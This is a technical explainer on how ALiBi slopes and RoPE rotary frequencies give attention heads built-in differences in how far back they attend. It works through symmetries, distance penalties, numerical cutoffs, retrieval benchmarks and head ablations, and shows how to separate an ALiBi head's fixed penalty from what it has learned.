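# Built-in recency from positional encodings: rotary frequencies and ALiBi slopes

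## Heads, channels and two ways to encode position

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in parallel through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the text so far and passes on a weighted mix of information from it. The weights come from comparing token vectors, which doesn't account for word order, so designers add a positional encoding. Two common encodings, ALiBi (attention with linear biases) and RoPE (rotary positional encoding), build in differences between parts of the network before training begins. ALiBi gives each head its own fixed penalty on distance, and RoPE gives each pair of dimensions inside a head its own fixed speed of rotation.

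The unequal start means that two trained heads can show the same attention pattern for different reasons. Researchers often plot a head's weights as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to, and name the head after the pattern. In an ALiBi model, a head with a steep penalty shows a bright stripe beside the diagonal, because every token puts nearly all its weight on the last few tokens. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) notes that such heads act as a sliding window over recent text. A head in a RoPE model can show the same stripe. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports heads of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token. Training made that head local, since RoPE does not force the pattern. The paper also proves that with random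 queries and keys the expected score under RoPE is zero at every distance, and that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the weight peak exactly there.

The grid cannot separate the two cases, because it shows only the attention weights that result from adding a fixed penalty and a learned preference together. Replacing the query and key weights of both heads with small random numbers would separate them, because the ALiBi head would keep its stripe and the RoPE head would lose it. A *built-in difference* between heads or channels is one that the encoding fixes before training, and a *learned specialisation* is one that training puts into the weights.

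### From token vectors to attention weights

Each token enters a layer as a vector x. A head multiplies that vector by two learned matrices to get a query, q = W_Q x, and a key, k = W_K x. The query of the token at position i is then compared with the key of the token at position j by a dot product, which gives the attention score

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. In a language model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every pair in which the key comes later than the query, so each token attends only to itself and to what precedes it. The distance from query to key is r = i − j, and it is never negative.

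The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

αᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ), with the sum running over all positions l up to i.

Three keys with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three scores does not change the weights, so only differences between scores matter. These differences are measured in nats. If one key scores one nat higher than another, its weight is e (about 2.7) times as large. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and passes the average through an output matrix. The layer then adds the results from all its heads.

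With no positional encoding (NoPE), the score is just the dot product above, and distance affects it only through information in the token vectors. A model can still pick up some information about position, because the causal mask lets later tokens attend to more tokens.

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the query and the key. Each head has its own slope m, which sets the penalty per token of distance and stays fixed during training.

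RoPE splits a head's queries and keys into pairs of coordinates, here called channels, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each channel has its own frequency ω, which in the original design ranges from one radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The attention score depends on the positions of the query and key only through the distance between them.

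RoPE is now the default, according to Schröder and colleagues. ALiBi models that researchers still study include BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT.

### Names for heads, and two measures of a model

A *previous-token head* puts most of its attention weight on the token just before the query. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measures this by averaging the weight that each token after the first in a sentence puts on the token before it. A *retrieval head* attends to a needed fact far back in the text so that the model can copy it. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of weight regardless of its meaning. Because the weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere.

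Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token in nats, measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18 tokens. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Press and colleagues' ALiBi model reached 17.60, while an otherwise identical model with an older encoding reached 18.67. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, and near context is enough to predict many of them, so a model can become much worse at using distant text with little change in perplexity. The needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a model can retrieve distant information. The tester puts a password or similar fact into a long document, at various distances from the end, and asks for it at the end. Schröder and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the document holds several keys with their values and the model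 must return the right value.

### What can be reshuffled without changing the model

A researcher might report that head 7 is local, or that dimension 12 of its keys carries syntax. Whether the 7 or the 12 means anything depends on a symmetry.

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 does not change the function it computes. The heads of a 16-head layer can be reordered in this way into about 21 trillion arrangements. No head is favoured at the start of training either, because standard initialisation draws every head's weights from the same distribution, and neither the data nor the loss depends on how the heads are numbered. Head 3 is therefore exactly as likely as head 7 to become the previous-token head.

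The dimensions inside a head have even more freedom. Take any invertible matrix S, multiply the queries by S, and multiply the keys by its inverse transpose. As Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, the two changes cancel:

(S⁻ᵀk) · (Sq) = kᵀS⁻¹Sq = k · q.

Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0). Their score is 1, and all of it comes from the first dimension. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The score is still 1, but half of it now comes from the second dimension. A claim that the first dimension produces the whole score is therefore no longer true, even though the model behaves exactly as before. A head with d dimensions has d² independent directions of change that leave its scores the same, or 4,096 when d is 64. In grouped-query attention, heads that share a set of keys must all use the same S,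 but that S can still be chosen freely.

The product of the two matrices, M = W_QᵀW_K, stays the same under every remixing and fixes the plain dot-product score of any pair of token vectors. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) used M to compare heads that behave alike under different encodings. For each of seven pretrained models, Li took the five strongest previous-token heads and measured how rotational their M was, meaning how much of the size of its eigenvalues lay in their imaginary parts. In the three RoPE models, these heads ranked high among all the heads of their model, with medians at the 79th to 89th percentile. In the ALiBi model, a version of BLOOM, the median was at the 26th. This fits how the two encodings work, since a RoPE head builds a fixed offset out of rotations, whereas ALiBi adds position outside the query-key product and so needs no rotation within it. The result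 is only suggestive because the sample has one ALiBi model, but it shows heads with the same job whose weights differ in a way the attention grid would not reveal.

ALiBi breaks the first symmetry. If a head with a steep slope and one with a shallow slope swap weights but keep their slopes, both get the wrong penalty. ALiBi preserves the second symmetry because it subtracts its penalty after the dot product and doesn't change the queries or keys.

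Under RoPE the reverse is true. Every head in a layer has the same set of frequencies, so renumbering the heads is as harmless as before. But RoPE puts a distance-dependent rotation between query and key, so S cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. A matrix that moved part of a fast channel into a slow one would make that part turn at the wrong speed. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that, outside degenerate cases, S can only rotate and rescale within each channel. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the degrees of freedom in choosing S from 4,096 to 64.

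| Encoding | Renumberings of heads that leave the model unchanged | Query-key remixings that leave every score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | all | any invertible matrix |
| ALiBi | only those in which each slope moves with its head | any invertible matrix |
| RoPE | all | rotation and rescaling within each channel |

RoPE still lets one double a channel's queries and halve its keys without changing the attention scores, so the length of the queries in a channel means little by itself. The product of the query and key lengths is meaningful, as is the angle between the query and the key. Claims about a RoPE model are therefore well defined for a whole channel but not for one of its two dimensions. Some models rotate only part of each head. Pythia, a family of research models, rotates a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest have the same freedom as in NoPE.

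### Where learned and built-in differences turn up

Training makes heads differ under every encoding, including those that treat all heads alike. With such an encoding, chance determines which head number takes on each learned role. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports four training runs that allow a direct check. All four used the same two-layer model, with eight heads per layer and a learned position encoding that does not distinguish between heads, and only the random seed changed. Counting heads from zero, the previous-token heads of the first layer were 1 and 4 in the original run, 1 alone in the second, 4 alone in the third, and 0 and 3 in the fourth. The repeats in the second and third runs could be coincidence, since two single heads would both land on one of the original two numbers about once in sixteen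 tries. The head that attends to the current token also varied and was 5, 6, 2 and 6 in the four runs.

Trott found much the same on a larger scale, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. Strong attention to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after around a thousand training steps, but its location in the model varied. Depth is a partial exception to this variation. Layers run in a fixed order, so a role may favour a certain depth even without help from the positional encoding. In Trott's data, attention to the previous token did weaken in later layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that heads in the middle layers vary most from one training run to another.

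Most published ALiBi models use the same list of slopes in every layer, so whatever the slopes cause should recur at the same head numbers across layers and models. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) looked for attention sinks in BLOOM, meaning heads that give more than half their weight to the first token. In the two models with 16 heads per layer, the sinks concentrated in heads 9 to 15. In the two with 32, they concentrated in heads 20 to 30 in one and 21 to 30 in the other. Within those bands, a given head number was a sink in 56 to 94% of the layers, which would be very unlikely if the numbering were arbitrary. By the paper's own formula, these high-numbered heads have the flattest penalties, although Schallon attributes the pattern to the steepest. Flat penalties explain the result better, because only heads with flat penalties can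 reach the first token of a long text. At a distance of 500 tokens, the flattest head of a 16-head layer loses about 2 nats and the steepest about 354. The sinks are still learned, but the slopes limit which heads can form them.

For RoPE, the corresponding sign is recurrence at the same rotary frequency across models, whatever the head number. For either encoding, the models compared must have been trained from separate random initializations, because two models fine-tuned from one parent will match on head numbers through inheritance.

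### How exact the symmetry is in practice

The argument so far concerns what a model computes, but the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, can also make some directions special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the individual coordinates of the vectors passed between layers were special, though in theory they should be no more so than any other direction. The paper provisionally attributed this to Adam, the most common family of optimisers, and ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error.

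Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so its updates depend on how the weights are rotated. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this in attention heads by training pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated by a random matrix. They stayed equivalent to within rounding error under plain gradient descent, but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end their products M differed by 56%. Singh had to leave out the normalisation that some models apply to queries and keys before the dot product, because with it the rotated copies would not have started out exactly equivalent.

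So the query and key dimensions of a trained head may be somewhat more meaningful than random directions, even without RoPE, but their index numbers have no meaning. Singh also shows that Adam's updates don't depend on the order of the coordinates, which applies to renumbering heads as well. If dimension 12 of an ALiBi head carries something recognisable in one training run, there is no reason to expect it at dimension 12 in the next.

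## Calculating the distance penalty ALiBi gives each head

With slope m and distance r, the attention score in an ALiBi head is

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m r.

Training can change only the first term, the *content score*. Press and colleagues do not divide the penalty by √d, so a slope of 1/2 lowers the attention score by half a nat per token of distance, whatever the head size. ALiBi adds nothing to the token vectors or the values, so the penalty is its only direct effect.

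Schröder and colleagues point out that the BLOOM and Falcon implementations add m·j to each score instead of subtracting m(i − j). The two versions differ by m·i, which is the same for every key for a given query, so the softmax produces identical weights.

In a layer of n heads, the steepest slope is 2^(−8/n) and the others are its successive powers, so head h gets slope m = 2^(−8h/n). With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With sixteen, they are those eight plus 1/√2 and the seven values midway, in exponent, between neighboring slopes.

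The flattest slope is 1/256 for any number of heads, so a larger model gets more heads within nearly the same range, not heads with a longer built-in reach. The steepest slope rises from 0.5 with 8 heads to 0.71 with 16, 0.84 with 32 and 0.92 with 64. When the number of heads is not a power of two, it is safer to read the slopes from the code than to trust the formula. For a nine-head model, the distances that Schröder and colleagues list correspond to 1/√2 followed by the eight slopes of an 8-head layer, not to powers of 2^(−8/9).

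Press and colleagues chose these slopes by experiment rather than deriving them from theory. They first let training adjust the slopes, but the resulting models did not perform well on texts longer than those used in training, and training ran 3% slower. They then tried about ten sets of slopes by hand on Wikipedia text. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1 that were more closely spaced near 0, as in a geometric sequence. The exact values mattered little. Even slopes drawn at random from an exponential distribution sometimes worked well, though the results varied a lot. Press and colleagues then used the chosen set unchanged on a corpus of books and in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. So finding a head with slope 1/16 in a trained model is not evidence that the model needed a head with that reach.

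### An eight-head layer worked through

If every key has the same content score, only the penalty separates the keys, and a key at distance r gets a weight proportional to e^(−mr). This weight halves every ln 2 / m tokens. In a long text, the most recent k tokens, including the query's own, together receive a share of 1 − e^(−mk) of the attention. Content scores are nearly equal at the start of training if small random initial parameters keep all the dot products close to zero.

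| Slope | Tokens for the weight to halve | Share of the last ten tokens | Penalty at 100 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 99% | 50 |
| 1/4 | 2.8 | 92% | 25 |
| 1/8 | 5.5 | 71% | 12.5 |
| 1/16 | 11 | 46% | 6.3 |
| 1/32 | 22 | 27% | 3.1 |
| 1/64 | 44 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1/128 | 89 | 8% | 0.78 |
| 1/256 | 177 | 4% | 0.39 |

The steepest head gives 39% of its weight to the current token and 24% to the previous one before it has learned anything. To get as much weight as the current token, a key 100 tokens back would need a content score 50 nats higher, which multiplies its weight by about 5 × 10²¹. Heads this steep are therefore local in practice, whatever they learn. In the flattest head, the same key needs a score only 0.39 nats higher, a factor of 1.5, so distance hardly restricts what the head can attend to. Schallon gives the same figure for the flattest head of a 16-head BLOOM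 model, and that head lies in the range where attention sinks concentrate.

The flattest head penalizes distance only slightly over a few hundred tokens, but at the far end of a 2,048-token text its penalty reaches 8 nats, which divides a key's weight by about 3,000. If all 2,048 tokens had equal scores before the penalty, the last ten would receive 4% of the weight in this head, compared with 0.5% without the penalty.

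In a head with slope m, a content advantage of c nats offsets the penalty up to a distance of c/m tokens. For an advantage of 5 nats, that distance is 10 tokens in the steepest head, 80 tokens in the head with slope 1/16, and 1,280 tokens in the flattest. Heads with intermediate slopes can become local or long-range, depending on how strong their learned preferences are.

### A sliding window with soft edges

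Each head's weight fades at its own rate, so an ALiBi layer works much like a set of sliding windows of different widths. Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Wavelet-Based Positional Representation for Long Context*, drew the attention maps of an 8-head ALiBi model trained on 512-token texts and run on 1,012 tokens. They used black for every weight of 0.001 or more, and the maps show wider windows in heads with smaller slopes.

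The formula alone predicts this widening, so learning is not needed to explain the overall pattern in the maps. If all keys matched the query equally well, the black band would be about 12 tokens wide in the steepest head and about 350 in the flattest. The colouring also makes flat heads look more local than they are. In the flattest head, about a quarter of the weight would lie outside the band, spread over keys that each receive less than 0.001.

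In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) tested the comparison with windows by changing the penalty and retraining. They trained models with 12 layers of 12 heads on 512-token stretches of scientific papers. Some models had all their slopes multiplied by the same factor, some used the same slope for every head, and some replaced the penalty with a hard window that blocked every key beyond a fixed distance. They then measured perplexity on the last token of each of 1,000 texts, varying how much of the preceding text the model received.

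| Penalty or window | Perplexity at length 512 | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi slopes | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
| All slopes 8 times steeper | 5.76 | 7.15 | 7.15 |
| All slopes 64 times flatter | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |
| Slope 1/4 in every head | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 |
| Slope 1/64 in every head | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| Hard window of 100 tokens | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Hard window of 320 tokens | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

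Narrow windows, whether soft or hard, keep the model stable on long texts but deprive it of useful context, while wide ones do well at the training length but break down beyond it. The standard mix of slopes largely avoids both problems. At the training length, though, a model with slope 1/64 in every head predicts ordinary text almost as well as one with the mix, with a perplexity of 5.60 against 5.57. We can infer little about retrieval from this, because perplexity largely fails to capture it.

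A model can use information from beyond a single head's window, because each layer can pass it further along. Twelve layers with a hard window of 100 tokens could in principle relay information across 1,200 tokens. Chi and colleagues measured how sensitive each prediction was to every earlier token. In the model with the 100-token window, the most recent 512 tokens accounted for over 99% of the total sensitivity. In the standard ALiBi model, it took about 2,048 tokens to reach 99%.

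A model can be sensitive to distant tokens without gaining from them. Press and colleagues tested a model trained at a length of 512 tokens, and it appeared to improve when they cut the test text into longer pieces. Perplexity fell from 19.73 on 512-token pieces to 18.40 on 3,072-token pieces. But tokens near the start of a piece have little context, and cutting the text into longer pieces leaves fewer of these tokens. Press and colleagues repeated the test so that every prediction had all the context the piece length allowed. Perplexity then barely changed, from 17.98 with 512 tokens of context to 18.3 with 3,072. They concluded that the model might not be using any text beyond its training length.

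### Where the weights round to zero

In exact arithmetic, an ALiBi weight never reaches zero. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and Schröder and colleagues calculated the distance at which each head's weights become zero in practice. Standard softmax code subtracts the highest score in a row from every score in that row before exponentiating. If a key's score is far enough below the highest, its exponential is too small for the number format and rounds to zero. Schröder and colleagues call the head *blind* to keys beyond that distance.

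For a BLOOM model with 16 heads, the paper lists a cutoff of 124 tokens for the steepest head and 22,358 for the flattest, again assuming equal content. The weights are not exactly zero at these distances. The paper's appendix shows that the figures correspond to an exponent of −87.34, below which the weights become *subnormal* numbers, which the computer stores with fewer and fewer significant digits. Exact zeros begin at −92.19 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, and at −103.28 in 32-bit format. Dividing these exponents by the slopes gives true cutoffs of 131 and 23,601 tokens in bf16, and 147 and 26,440 in 32-bit format. The paper's shorter cutoffs are correct on hardware that treats subnormal numbers as zero.

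Differences in content move these cutoffs. A key with a 10-nat advantage keeps a weight above zero for another 14 tokens in BLOOM's steepest head and for another 2,560 in its flattest. A strong match close to the query raises the highest score in the row, so distant keys fall below the threshold sooner.

For a query at position 2,048 in a 16-head layer, 35.6% of the weights are exactly zero in bf16. All of them belong to the eight steepest heads, since the other eight do not reach their cutoffs within that length. Schröder and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they counted zeros in BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT. Starting at around one and a half times their training length, all three models became much worse at predicting text, but the decline did not track the share of zeros.

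A steep head would be local even without the cutoff. When all tokens have equal content scores, BLOOM's steepest head gives 99% of its weight to the last seven tokens, so calling it a 124-token window overstates its practical width by a factor of more than 15.

### Retraining with other slopes

To test whether the zeros do harm, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters, 30 layers and nine heads per layer on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained five copies of each version from different random seeds, kept the data order fixed, and used training texts of 2,048 tokens.

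Three versions changed the slopes to move the cutoffs. *Steep* placed them between 128 and 512 tokens, so that every head would go blind early. *Safe* placed them between 2,048 and 4,096, so that no head would go blind within the training length. *Wide* spread them from 16 to 4,096. Four other changes were possible fixes:

- *Clamping* stops the penalty from growing past 87 nats.
- *Soft capping* squeezes every content score into the range from −50 to 50.
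- *Explicit slopes* spread the cutoffs from 32 to 8,192 tokens.
- *Log distances* replace r with ln(r + 1) in the penalty.

Besides the two needle tests, the researchers used a passkey test, which gives the password twice at the start, followed by repetitive filler. A score of 1 means perfect retrieval at every distance. The table gives average scores for distances within the training length and, after the slash, for distances up to twice that length. The slopes for the changed versions follow from the published cutoffs and formulas.

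| Version | Slopes, steepest to flattest | Passkey | One needle | Several keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 0.71 to 1/256 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| Steep | 0.68 to 1/6 | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.45 / 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Safe | 1/23 to 1/47 | 0.98 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.01 | 0.23 / 0.01 |
| Wide | 5.5 to 1/47 | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.01 |
| Clamping | standard | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.10 |
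| Soft capping | standard | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.07 |
| Explicit slopes | 2.7 to 1/94 | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Log distances | standard, on ln(r + 1) | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
| Log distances, matched slopes | 2.6 to 1.0, on ln(r + 1) | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.42 |
| The same with soft capping | 2.6 to 1.0, on ln(r + 1) | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
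| RoPE, for comparison | none | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.00 |

Some of the scores behind these averages vary widely between seeds. The standard model's passkey score within the training length has a standard deviation of 0.24, so its deficit against Safe or Wide on that test is uncertain. The needle scores within the training length vary less, with standard deviations of around 0.05.

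Clamping made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because a clamped penalty of 87 nats still leaves a distant key with a relative weight of about 10⁻³⁸, too small to affect the output. Schröder and colleagues suggest that exact zeros might matter more during training, since a key with zero weight sends back no learning signal while a key with a tiny weight sends back a little. But their clamped models were trained from scratch and did no better, so any effect did not show at this size.

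The slopes themselves mattered much more. Schröder and colleagues attribute Safe's weak needle scores to its lack of steep heads, but the calculated slopes suggest that the cause is its lack of flat heads. Safe's flattest slope is about 1/47, so a key 1,000 tokens away loses 21 nats even in that head, compared with 4 nats in the flattest standard one. Wide has some very steep heads but the same flattest slope as Safe, and it scored about the same with one needle (0.47 against 0.46). Explicit slopes, which go down to 1/94, reached 0.50, and the standard slopes reached 0.65. A head can therefore avoid numerical blindness completely and still be far too steep for direct retrieval.

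But Steep, with no slope below about 1/6, did almost as well as Safe on one needle and scored 0.85 on the passkey within the training length. Even its flattest head applies a penalty of 170 nats over 1,000 tokens, far more than enough to round a weight to zero. The password must have travelled through intermediate tokens, moving a little further at each layer. Results from models with different depths but about the same number of parameters support this explanation. With the standard slopes, the passkey score rose from 0.58 with 15 layers to 0.80 with 30 and 0.91 with 45. The score for one needle did not rise steadily (0.57, 0.65 and 0.61), so relaying seems to help more when the password appears twice amid repetitive filler.

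### Why log distances need their own slopes

Replacing r with ln(r + 1) makes a key's weight proportional to (r + 1)^(−m), which falls quickly over the first few tokens and then more and more slowly. At long distances, each doubling of r adds about 0.7m nats to the penalty, whereas a linear penalty doubles.

With the standard slopes, using log distances leaves no head that focuses on nearby tokens. In a 2,048-token text where all tokens have equal content scores, a head with a slope of 0.71 gives the last ten tokens 14% of its weight, compared with 99.9% under the linear penalty. Log distances alone improved passkey retrieval far beyond the training length, but they lowered needle-in-a-haystack scores at those lengths and made the models slightly worse at predicting text.

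For the matched version, Schröder and colleagues chose a distance for each head, from 32 to 8,192 tokens, and set the slope so that the penalty at that distance was 9.2 nats, which divides a key's weight by about 10,000. The steepest head again gives about 99% of its weight to the last ten tokens, but its penalty at 2,048 tokens is only 20 nats, compared with about 1,450 for the steepest head in the standard version. The flattest head's penalty is about the same as its standard counterpart's at 2,048 tokens and about half as large at 4,096.

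The matched version raised the score for one needle from 0.65 to 0.86 within the training length and from 0.13 to 0.67 beyond it. Its loss on held-out text was slightly worse than standard ALiBi's, at 2.856 nats per token against 2.846, so perplexity alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Removing heads from both ends

Schröder and colleagues also took the trained standard models and disabled one or more heads in every layer. Disabling the flattest head lowered the passkey score within the training length from 0.80 to 0.34 and the score for one needle from 0.65 to 0.07. Disabling the second-flattest head instead lowered the scores further, to 0.02 and 0.00, so the flattest head is not necessarily the one that retrieval depends on most. Disabling a head from the middle of the list lowered them only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.60.

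Disabling the steepest head reduced both scores to zero. Schröder and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that retrieval needs both very steep and very flat heads, but the evidence is stronger for the flat ones. Removing the flattest head lowered the average on three language tests only from 53.9 to 51.3, about as much as removing the middle head did, so the damage was specific to retrieval. Removing the steepest head lowered that average to 40.8, so the model may have failed at retrieval because losing its main source of nearby context impaired it generally. The ablations also show only what a trained model relies on, since a model trained without such heads might have learned to retrieve information another way.

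Training results with a different mix of heads give some further support. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, gave half the heads ALiBi penalties and the other half no positional encoding, equivalent to a slope of zero. They report that this mix worked best with every kind of attention they tested, including ordinary softmax. With softmax, a four-layer model trained on 64-token sequences looked up stored key-value pairs with 97.8% accuracy in sequences 64 times as long.

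They also replaced the softmax with entmax, a function that gives exactly zero weight to any key whose score falls below a threshold. In an ALiBi head, the penalty grows with distance and eventually pushes every distant key below that threshold. The soft window then becomes a hard one, with a cutoff that depends on the text and often comes well before the distance at which rounding would have any effect.

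## Separating the slope from what an ALiBi head has learned

An attention map shows weights that already include ALiBi's penalty. The model's code gives the exact slope, though, so anyone reading the map can take the penalty out again. Consider one query and two of its keys, at distances r₁ and r₂, with weights α₁ and α₂. The softmax divides both weights by the same total, which cancels from their ratio and leaves

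ln(α₁/α₂) = (c₁ − c₂) − m(r₁ − r₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the content scores. Moving the penalty to the other side gives the part that comes from the queries and keys:

c₁ − c₂ = ln(α₁/α₂) + m(r₁ − r₂).

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.50 to a key at distance 1 and 0.05 to a key at distance 9. The first weight is ten times the second, so their logarithms differ by 2.30 nats, and the keys are 8 tokens apart.

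| Slope | Nats due to the penalty | Nats due to content | Preference in the queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.00 | −1.70 | far key, by a factor of 5.5 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.30 | near key, by a factor of 1.4 |
| 1/16 | 0.50 | 1.80 | near key, by a factor of 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 0.125 | 2.18 | near key, by a factor of 8.8 |

The attention map is the same at slopes 1/4, 1/64 and 1/2, with the near key receiving ten times the weight of the far one. At slope 1/4, the penalty explains most of the difference, and the query-key scores for the two tokens are nearly equal. At slope 1/64, nearly all of the difference comes from the queries and keys. At slope 1/2, the head has learned to favour the far key, but the penalty outweighs that preference.

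Multiplying each weight in a row of the map by e^(mr) and rescaling the row to sum to one gives the attention that the head's queries and keys would produce without the penalty. This fails where a weight has rounded to zero, as happens beyond about 131 tokens in BLOOM's steepest head, so for long texts it is safer to read the dot products directly. When combining many queries, it is better to average the log ratios than the weights. If the near key gets 100 times the far key's weight for one query (0.50 and 0.005) and the same weight for another (0.40 and 0.40), the mean log ratio is 2.30 nats, but the log of the ratio of the mean weights is only 0.80.

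The content score left after the subtraction can still depend on distance. Nearby words tend to share a topic, and token vectors can pick up positional information from the causal mask and from earlier ALiBi layers. Plotting the average content score against distance, after subtracting each query's mean, shows any such dependence. If the curve falls with distance in a head with a small ALiBi slope, the head has learned to favor nearby tokens.

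### Locality scores mix the two sources

Researchers often summarise a head by the share of its attention that stays close to the query. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, give a typical definition, which they adapted from earlier work on the language model BERT. They add up the head's weights at each distance over many queries and divide by the total to get a distribution p(r). The locality score for a window of W tokens is then

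s = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(W − 1).

In an ALiBi head, the penalty alone can produce almost any locality score. For a ten-token window, an untrained head scores 0.46 with slope 1/16 but only 0.04 with slope 1/256. The flatter head also reaches 0.46 if training raises the content scores of the last ten tokens by 3.1 nats. The scores then match, even though the first head has learned nothing about distance and the second has learned a strong preference for recent tokens. A locality score for an ALiBi head should therefore be reported with the same head's untrained score.

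The locality score can also mislead in models without slopes. Ghaddar and colleagues used it to choose which heads of Qwen3, a family of RoPE models, to restrict to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens without retraining. Restricting the highest-scoring half of the heads cut the smallest model's average on needle-in-a-haystack tests from 92.7 to 12.3. Choosing heads with a search that tried different combinations and measured retrieval directly kept the average at 78.3. The gap was smaller in the three larger models, which averaged 81 to 87 with the locality score and 86 to 94 with the search. A head may put nearly all its weight on nearby tokens at most positions and still matter for retrieval at the few positions where it attends to distant ones.

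A head's importance for long-range retrieval also seems to depend on the other heads. The search chose one set of heads when restricting a quarter of them and another when restricting half, and 26 to 30% of the heads in the smaller set were missing from the larger one. Ghaddar and colleagues take this as evidence that heads change roles when others are restricted. Some of these changes may instead be noise, since the search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

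### What the subtraction cannot tell

Removing the penalty from a trained head shows the penalty's direct effect, but not what the head would have learned with another slope, because the queries and keys adapt to the penalty throughout training. A head with slope 1/4 favours recent tokens from the start, so there is little pressure during training to build the same preference into its queries and keys. Its content scores may then show no trend with distance, even though the head might have learned a strong local preference with a slope of 1/256. A head with a steep slope may also develop unusually large content scores to reach a useful token several positions back, which would be unnecessary with a flatter slope.

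Removing the penalty from a trained model does not answer the question either. Every later layer would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, and that damage would mix with the effect of the missing penalty. Finding out what a head would have learned requires retraining the model, as in Schröder and colleagues' comparison of slope schedules.

### First-token sinks in BLOOM

BLOOM shows how ALiBi slopes can affect which heads learn a behavior without themselves producing that behavior. In the four BLOOM models that Schallon examined, 31 to 44% of the heads are first-token sinks. These sinks are concentrated among the heads with the flattest slopes, although Schallon attributes them to the steepest slopes.

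The paper's appendix argues that head 15, the flattest of 16, comes to prefer the first token because it applies a penalty of 0.39 nats at position 100 and none at position 0. That argument measures distance from the start of the text, but ALiBi measures it back from the query, so for any later query the first token is the farthest key and gets the largest penalty. The confusion may come from BLOOM's code, which adds m·j instead of subtracting a penalty, giving the first token a value of zero and every later key a positive value.

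Subtracting the ALiBi bias therefore reveals a stronger learned preference for a sink token than the attention map suggests. Suppose the query at position 100 in head 15 gives 0.80 of its weight to the first token and 0.002 to the token at position 50. The log ratio is 5.99 nats. The penalty lowers the first token's score by 0.20 nats more than the other token's, so the first token's query-key score must be 6.19 nats higher.

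The same arithmetic shows which heads can form a sink. The table gives the content advantage, in nats, that the first token needs to receive half of a query's weight if all other tokens have equal content scores.

| Head (of 16) | Slope | Query at position 100 | Query at position 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 71.4 | 354 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 19.5 | 90.2 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 7.5 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 0.011 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
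| 15 | 0.0039 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| No penalty | 0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

A sink needs hardly more content advantage in the flattest head than it would with no positional encoding, but in the steepest head it would need far more than a head is likely to learn. A steep head may also have less use for a sink, since the penalty already puts its weight on the current token and the one before by default.

The bands start at similar slopes in all four models, which fits this account. The starting slope is 1/32 in the models with 16 heads per layer, and 1/38 and 1/45 in the two with 32. But in both 32-head models the band stops at head 30, one short of the flattest, so a flat slope does not guarantee a sink.

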